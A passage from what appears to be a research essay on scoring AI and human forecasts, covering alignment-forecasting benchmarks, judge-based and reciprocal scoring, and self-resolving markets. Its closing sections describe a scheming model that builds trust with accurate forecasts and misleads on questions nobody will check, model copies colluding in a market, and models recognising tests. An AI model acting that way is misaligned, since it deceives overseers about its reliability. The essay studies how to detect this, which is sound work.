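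*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies the idea to alignment. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given data set will cause a particular failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure. In one version, the forecaster also sees what happened when weaker models trained on the same data. This is similar to judging a stronger model from a model organism. The researchers found that leading models are "not naturally good" at these forecasts. With better forecasts, developers could change the training data before they create a misaligned model.

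### The missing failures

Failed experiments are less likely to be published, so a benchmark built from papers gives a distorted picture of research. CUSP's natural-science events all come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and most of its AI events come from lists of popular papers. Wen and colleagues compared ideas from the same paper, where the new method usually beats the older ones, so a model could do well by recognizing which idea the paper was promoting. They checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had done better. Still, the system learned only from ideas in published papers, and it was less accurate on the unpublished projects.

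Publication bias can make a harmful forecaster look helpful. Suppose 100 teams test new oversight methods and 30 of the methods work. If 27 of the successful teams publish, but only 21 of the other 70 do, then 56% of the published methods work. A forecaster who learns from the literature would give every method a 56% chance of working. Always saying 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The forecaster scores slightly better than that in a backtest on the published results (0.246), but worse on all 100 methods (0.279).

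To avoid the bias, researchers have to choose the experiments before anyone knows the results and then count all of them. Bansal and colleagues came close. They left out only 19 of their 288 ideas, because of failed runs or unusable predictions. Testing models on finished alignment research, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, would therefore require laboratories' internal records as well as their papers.

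### What a correct forecast leaves open

A correct forecast shows that the forecaster foresaw the result, but not that the experiment was worth running or that anyone interpreted it correctly. In 1887, for example, a physicist could have correctly predicted that Michelson and Morley would fail to detect Earth's motion through the aether, and then wrongly explained the failure by saying that Earth drags the aether along.

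*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared forecasts with the value of the experiments. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, in sets of five. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. It also ranked each set from most to least worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank.

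The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always giving the pass rate from the other papers. But the agents' research into their own experiments gave them no clear advantage. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well.

Whether an experiment passed its threshold was a poor measure of what it had shown. Four agents tested the hypothesis that a language model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of the agents had set their threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their results passed. The fourth had set its threshold at 8 points, and its result failed. Among all experiments that AI auditors judged sound, the reviewers rated 20% of the passing results as inconclusive and 50% of the failing results as informative,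 mostly as evidence against the hypothesis being tested.

The agents weren't clearly good at choosing experiments either. In 38% of sets, their top choice was the experiment the AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent wrote down first did almost as well. The agents' top choices passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their bottom choices, so the agents may have favored experiments with predictable results.

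Rewarding accurate forecasts could make this worse. As in the bank-run example, predictable outcomes lead to better Brier scores, so an agent that picks its own experiments can improve its score by asking questions with obvious answers. A tester can prevent this by having someone else choose the experiments, but then the test no longer measures how well the agent chooses them.

Interpreting results needs a separate test too. In Jaffe and Sherburn's main experiment, Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time on average. But the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The benchmark also gave every researcher a fixed problem and a clear score, so it didn't test whether they could pick a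 problem worth solving.

No later event settles whether an experiment was worth running, so testers tend to rely on opinion. In Kanke's study, all the ratings of value came from AI models. Comparing models with human experts doesn't solve the problem, since experts can share a blind spot. Models also matched expert preferences little better than chance in a 2026 Anthropic study of AI safety research proposals, which Kanke cites.

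In alignment, a forecast is also only as useful as the test it predicts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the evaluations don't measure honesty well, the model could predict them perfectly without learning what makes a model honest.

### Free-text forecasts need a judge

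CUSP's multiple-choice questions include the right approach among the options, whereas real researchers have to find it themselves. When models had to describe an approach without options, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score the answers for qualities such as feasibility, novelty and technical detail. These scores can't be checked against the published result, because an approach that differs from the paper's might also have worked, so this part of the test again depends on a judge without an answer key.

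To check the judge, three researchers scored 60 of the answers using the same instructions. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the judge's (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.55). The average difference was 0.75 points out of 10, which is more than the 0.6-point difference between the average scores of the two models that wrote these answers on the full benchmark. The similarity of the answers may have lowered the correlation. Each answer also had only one human score, so it isn't clear how well two people would have agreed.

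Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to score one kind of free text without such a judge. One agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent reads only these and predicts the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version scores higher when the predictions are more accurate. This score would show whether the condensed version kept the important information, but not whether the original conclusions were correct.

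### Turning one judgment into four questions

Some research judgments can be split into forecasts that need no judge. Take the judgment "this oversight method will hold up on stronger models". Suppose the method uses one AI model to point out possible errors in another's answers, and in an experiment it raised non-expert reviewers' accuracy from 60% to 75% on problems with known answers. In January 2027, a forecaster could give probabilities for these four questions:

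| Question | Deadline | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's next flagship model, will the method raise reviewers' accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on 500 new problems? | June 30, 2027 | A stronger model |
| If the testers instruct that model to hide its errors, will reviewers who use the method catch at least 70% of its wrong answers? | September 30, 2027 | Deliberate deception |
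| Will the method raise accuracy by at least 10 points when reviewers look for known bugs in research code? | December 31, 2027 | A new kind of task |
| Will an outside team, chosen in advance, find a gain of at least 10 points on the strongest model then available? | March 31, 2028 | Independent replication |

The testers should also decide in advance what happens if the developer releases no new model or the outside team doesn't finish. Canceling the question is reasonable, but if the method's inventors can cancel it after seeing early results, failures will be missing from the record here too.

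The forecaster should also say how likely it is that all four answers will be "yes". Suppose the separate forecasts are 80%, 50%, 60% and 70%. If the results were independent, the chance of four "yes" answers would be about 17%. If they depended on the same things, it could be as high as 50%. Any forecast from 0% to 50% is consistent with the separate forecasts, so a consistency check can't show which is most accurate. Showing that requires outcomes from many such sets of questions.

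Four successes would not fully settle the original judgment. All the tests use problems with known answers, so they can't show whether the method works on problems that experts can't solve. A model that follows an instruction to hide its errors may hide them differently from one that schemes on its own, and a scheming model might recognize the test and behave well. Someone also has to decide whether a 10-point gain is enough to rely on, and how much these results should count when the next model is much stronger than any tested.

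## Questions that resolve too late or never

The last of those four questions about an oversight method has a deadline in March 2028, and a developer may have to decide whether to rely on the method long before then. Other questions take decades to resolve, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A question about what would have happened under a policy nobody adopted never resolves. Researchers have tried to score answers to such questions immediately, by checking the answers for contradictions or comparing them with a trusted judge's conclusions or other people's forecasts.

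### Questions that stay open until 2028

Paleka and colleagues added a set of long-range questions to their consistency benchmark. They asked a language model to write questions about events before January 1, 2028, as if it were October 1, 2024. Without the October date, the model might have asked about events that had already happened but were too recent to be in its training data. One question asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and another whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. The team kept 900 questions that passed an automated check for clarity. From these they built 300 sets of related questions for each of the ten consistency checks, or 3,000 sets in all.

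Testers can already score forecasts on these sets for consistency, but the team ran only one forecaster on them, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. It failed 66% of the conditional sets, 49% of the negation sets and 7% of the consequence sets. A trader could guarantee an average profit of 0.029 against GPT-4o across all ten checks, compared with 0.042 against a forecaster that always says 50%. The small Qwen model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored about the same as GPT-4o on the 2028 questions, both before and after its training. GPT-4o is far more capable, so either the measure misses most of the difference in skill or the two models differ little on long-range questions, and testers can't tell which until the questions resolve.

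When the questions resolve, testers can calculate Brier scores and see whether the forecasters with fewer contradictions were also more accurate. The original study found that they were on questions that resolved within months. The same result here would extend that finding to about three years, but it would still be weak evidence about forecasts thirty years out.

The number of forecasters matters more in this test than the number of questions. If the true correlation is 0.5, a tester needs about 29 independent forecasters for an 80% chance of detecting it, and ten versions of one model don't count as ten independent forecasters. Testers don't have to collect every forecast in advance. A model with public weights gains no new information after its training ends, so testers can still collect forecasts from a 2024 model in 2028 if they keep it off the web. This may not be possible with older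 private models, because companies may have withdrawn them by then.

Some questions will also resolve early. The Australian question covers only three full calendar years, so one year of weak growth settles it as "no". A tester who scores only the questions that have already resolved will have an unrepresentative sample, as in the backtests described earlier. Most of the questions may also ask about changes that never happen. If 90% resolve to "no", a forecaster who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

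Training on the public questions doesn't give a model the answers, because nobody has them yet. But a developer could train a model to pass these particular checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest that future versions keep some questions secret.

### Predicting a trusted judge

Another approach replaces the missing outcome with the verdict of someone whose judgment people trust. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a trial in which a crowd predicted what a researcher would conclude about the history of industrialization:

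1. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*. One was that Britain's laws favored industry more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each claim and gave a first estimate of how likely it was to be true.
2. Forecasters predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes of research. The organizers paid them according to how much they improved on the crowd's average.
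3. Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and studied them for six hours. She could read the evidence that forecasters had posted, but the organizers had removed their predictions and opinions.
4. She then saw the full comments and could change her verdicts. She changed none.

The forecasters didn't know which claims the judge would draw, so they had a reason to work on all of them. An organizer could ask about 100 claims and have the judge study only ten, but would have to raise the reward for each judged claim to keep the incentive the same.

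A group of 19 forecasters, recruited mostly from people already interested in forecasting, had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, where zero is perfect. This is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to a claim that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about −4, similar to giving 5% to something that then happens. But much of the forecasters' advantage may have come from being less certain than she was, rather than from knowing what she would find. The organizers offer this as one explanation for why the first two forecasts on each question accounted for most of the improvement.

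A second group, made up of online crowdworkers, also scored about −4. They had less time and didn't know who the judge was, so the result doesn't show that only experienced forecasters can do the task.

The organizers estimated that getting the 19 forecasters' answer to a question cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand, even without counting the organizers' own time. For the same money, the forecasters supplied about 73% as much information as she did. A larger trial might cost less per question, and forecasters, unlike a judge, can work in parallel. The trial had only one judge and eight judged claims, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does. Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' evidence, which may have moved her verdicts toward their predictions.

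The estimate of the forecasters' value assumes that Van Nostrand was unbiased. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. The organizers found her highly consistent, but this test would not detect a mistake that she made every time.

A score based on a judge's verdicts includes the judge's errors. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and the judge accepts all 60 along with 20 false ones that share a flaw she can't see. One forecaster predicts her verdicts perfectly, another knows which claims are true, and both answer with complete certainty. The first gets a perfect score, while the second is marked wrong on the 20 false claims the judge accepted.

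| Forecaster | Brier score against the judge | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the judge perfectly | 0 | 0.20 |
| Knows the truth | 0.20 | 0 |

The organizer would reward the wrong forecaster. More forecasters and larger prizes would only produce better predictions of the judge's decisions, including her mistakes. A model trained this way would have the same incentive as the reporter that learns to imitate a human observer.

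As a partial remedy, the organizer can ask each forecaster for two numbers: their prediction of the judge's verdict and their own belief. Someone who predicts the judge well but still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. The organizer can't score forecasters' own beliefs, however, so a disagreement shows where the judge should look again but not who is right.

### Predicting other forecasters

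Reciprocal scoring needs no judge because it scores forecasters on how well they predict one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with good forecasting records into separate teams and paying each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. They designed it partly for questions about the effects of policies, which ordinary conditional forecasts can get wrong. A government is more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that mandates save lives.

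The hope is that everyone looks for the truth because they expect the others to. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. But other answers can be Schelling points too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they all expect the same one of these answers, nobody gains by switching. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, 500 million is the only stable answer, provided that everyone who does the work reaches the same number.

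Forecasters may ignore private information, such as an important article in a little-known language, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one model with the same tools might all find it or all miss it, so adding copies would help much less.

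Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather about four weeks ahead. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. They told a third group that nobody would score its forecasts. The table gives the median error relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

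| Group | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 |
| Scored against the superforecaster panel | −0.52 |
| Unscored | −0.34 |

The two scored groups did about equally well on this measure. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better. But the superforecasters who took the survey had been promised prizes for accuracy. If they were the panel, as seems likely, real outcomes still influenced the results indirectly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody's reward depends on outcomes.

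In a second study, in summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Official counts were just under 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. These misses show that forecasters can converge on a number that is far too low, though they don't show that the policy rankings were wrong. Later research supported some of the rankings but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

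The incentives also affected what people reported. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants said they hadn't always given their exact beliefs.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts of disasters that threaten humanity's survival. Forecasters paid only on outcomes should put the chance of extinction at 0%, whatever they believe, because nobody would be left to pay those who predicted it. Reciprocal scoring avoids this incentive if the forecasters expect one another to be honest.

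### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, work out when paying people for agreement makes honesty the best strategy. In their market, forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts, and states a new probability. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster moves the probability from $q_0$ to $q$, and the last forecast is $r$, the payment is

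$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

For example, a forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The average payment is highest when the forecaster's report, $q$, equals the value they expect for the last forecast, $r$. As in the earlier debate example, an honest forecaster who believes 70% should expect later forecasts to average 70%.

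Lying can still benefit a forecaster if the last forecaster has too little information of their own. Suppose each person receives one private clue, and weak and strong clues are equally common. Weak clues point to the right answer 60% of the time and strong ones 80%. The first forecaster starts at 50%, gets a weak clue for "yes", and now believes "yes" is 60% likely. They can truthfully report 60% or claim 80%, as if the clue were strong.

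| First forecast | Average last forecast, one more clue | Expected payment, one more clue | Expected payment, very many more clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 80% (exaggerated) | 77% | **0.152** | −0.085 |

With one more clue, exaggerating misleads the last forecaster and earns more than seven times as much as honesty. With very many more clues, the last forecast averages 60% whatever the first person said, so exaggerating loses money. In this example, about ten more clues are enough to make it unprofitable.

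Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the final few forecasters a flat fee and score only people who came much earlier. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy for everyone who expects the others to be honest. The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly and start with the same view of how likely the event is and how the clues relate to it. The clues must also be independent given the true answer. If the answer is "yes", for instance, one person getting a misleading clue must not make it more likely that another person does.

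This last assumption may not hold for AI models that learned from the same data. Suppose ten models have all read the same article, which justifies a 60% forecast for "yes". If each model treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence, their combined forecast rises to 98%. The first model then receives 0.175 for moving the forecast from 50% to 60%, even if the article is wrong. The models could avoid double counting if they knew that they shared the article, but the later forecasts would then add no information, and the market would no longer protect against exaggeration.

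A model that spots the error has the opposite incentive. If it believes the probability is 20% but expects the last forecast to be 90% whatever it says, it loses 0.78 by moving the market from 50% to 20% and gains 0.37 by moving it to 90%. This follows from the payment formula, but how much it matters depends on how similar real models' errors are. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't run the market, and they call empirical tests the most important next step.

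Such a market also has stable patterns of behavior other than honesty. In one, everyone repeats the previous forecast, but this isn't attractive because nobody earns anything. In another, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", and if the market starts at 50%, they earn as much as honest forecasters would. People would find it hard to coordinate this swap in secret, but copies of one model might do it without communicating, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

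Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of reviewers say a proof contains an error, but reviewers typically predicted that only 10% would. The reviewers who reported an error each score $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ for their answer, while those who found none score $\ln(0.7/0.9) = -0.25$. The minority scores higher because people who see the error often know that others will miss it, while people who miss it don't expect anyone to find one.

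The method assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and who each treat their own answer as evidence of how common that answer is. Karger and colleagues cite later work in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But if no reviewer can see the error, the method has no informed minority to reward. It would fail in the same way if AI models shared blind spots.

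### Does accuracy last over longer horizons?

Testers could use short-range questions to measure skill on distant ones if skill carried over from one to the other, but the evidence is thin. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of past forecasts covering ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and the data needed to check them was often missing. An agency that measured a quantity when the forecast was made may no longer measure it reliably when the forecast comes due.

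One exception is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from experts in 1988 and 1997, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The forecasts covered the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of them resolved in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer time ranges on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

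This is some evidence that a forecaster who does well on five-year forecasts about a topic will keep part of that advantage over longer periods. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well. The limitations they list also include small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for the experts to think. The specialists' advantage depended partly on which events happened. It grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war had happened.

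Longer horizons also require forecasters to compound risk correctly. A constant 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century, but some people add the yearly risks and say 100%, while others average them and say 1%. But correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because errors can cancel, as Tetlock and colleagues warn. Suppose the true risk is 3% every five years, which comes to 14% over 25 years. A forecaster who wrongly gives 10% for the first five years and compounds it correctly will say 41%. Another who starts with the same 10% but raises it only to 15% for the full 25 years will be almost exactly right by luck.

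Superforecasters' records don't settle the question either. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that superforecasters excelled in tournaments where questions resolved quickly and covered events that the question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the winning program's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals and comparison groups. As of 2022, nobody had tested whether the same methods could produce good forecasts of rare catastrophes, and the paper gives statistical reasons to expect the methods to help less as events become rarer.

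Judging forecasts of rare events by their outcomes is slow. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. Even 100 years without it would favor the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5.

AI forecasters have even shorter records. ForecastBench began in 2024 and can't yet score its ten-year questions, so the best AI systems have matched superforecasters only on near-term questions. Both the AI systems and the superforecasters could be much worse at distant ones.

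### Answers that nobody will check

Accuracy on questions that resolve soon might not carry over to questions that resolve late or never, partly because distant questions are harder. A model may also be able to tell which of its answers someone will check, because questions that resolve usually have a near deadline and a precise resolution rule, while questions that never resolve tend to be vague. Suppose developers reward a model for accuracy where outcomes are available and for human approval everywhere else. The model can earn the full reward by giving its best estimate on the checkable questions and a pleasing answer on the rest. A model that always gives its best estimate would have the same forecasting record, so developers can't use the record to tell the two apart.

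Training could teach the model different habits for different kinds of question, without the model intending to deceive anyone. A scheming model could also deliberately build trust with accurate forecasts and mislead people only when it expects no outcome to expose it. This second case is more dangerous, and a longer record of good forecasts might make people trust such a model more.

The closest evidence on whether this argument about incentives holds for people comes from the reciprocal scoring experiment, where participants who knew nobody would score them forecast less accurately. They also spent less time on the task (a median of 37 minutes, compared with 41 for those scored against outcomes), so lower effort may explain part of the difference. The experiment doesn't show that they misreported their beliefs.

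Ordinary forecasting benchmarks can't show whether a model behaves differently when it expects no check, because they score only the answers that someone checks. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions with known outcomes, and it also became somewhat more consistent on the 2028 questions, which have no outcomes yet. This is a small clue, but the experiment didn't test whether expecting no check changed the model's behavior.

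A tester could check whether a model's accuracy depends on expecting to be scored by asking it the same questions with two different prompts. One prompt gives a deadline and says that someone will score the answer, and the other says that nobody ever will. If the second set of forecasts has worse Brier scores once the questions resolve, the model is less accurate when it doesn't expect to be scored. Equal scores would be reassuring only if the model believed the prompts, and a capable model might not, because it could recognize that the questions are easy to score in both cases.

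Random checks help when answers can be checked but checking takes a lot of work. Suppose a misleading answer gains a model 1 point if nobody checks it and loses 20 points if someone does. Checking one answer in ten at random makes the expected result $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$, so the model does better by answering honestly. This is why Van Nostrand's forecasters couldn't know which claims she would study. But the method works only if each question has some chance of a reliable check. If a model can identify a question that no one can check, it faces no chance of a penalty for a misleading answer.

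Logic can still connect some checkable answers to uncheckable ones. If a model gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by the end of 2027, it must give at least a 20% chance by the end of 2060. A misleading answer of 5% for 2060 would contradict a forecast that people can score in 2028. But the model could give any answer from 20% to 100% for 2060 without contradicting itself.
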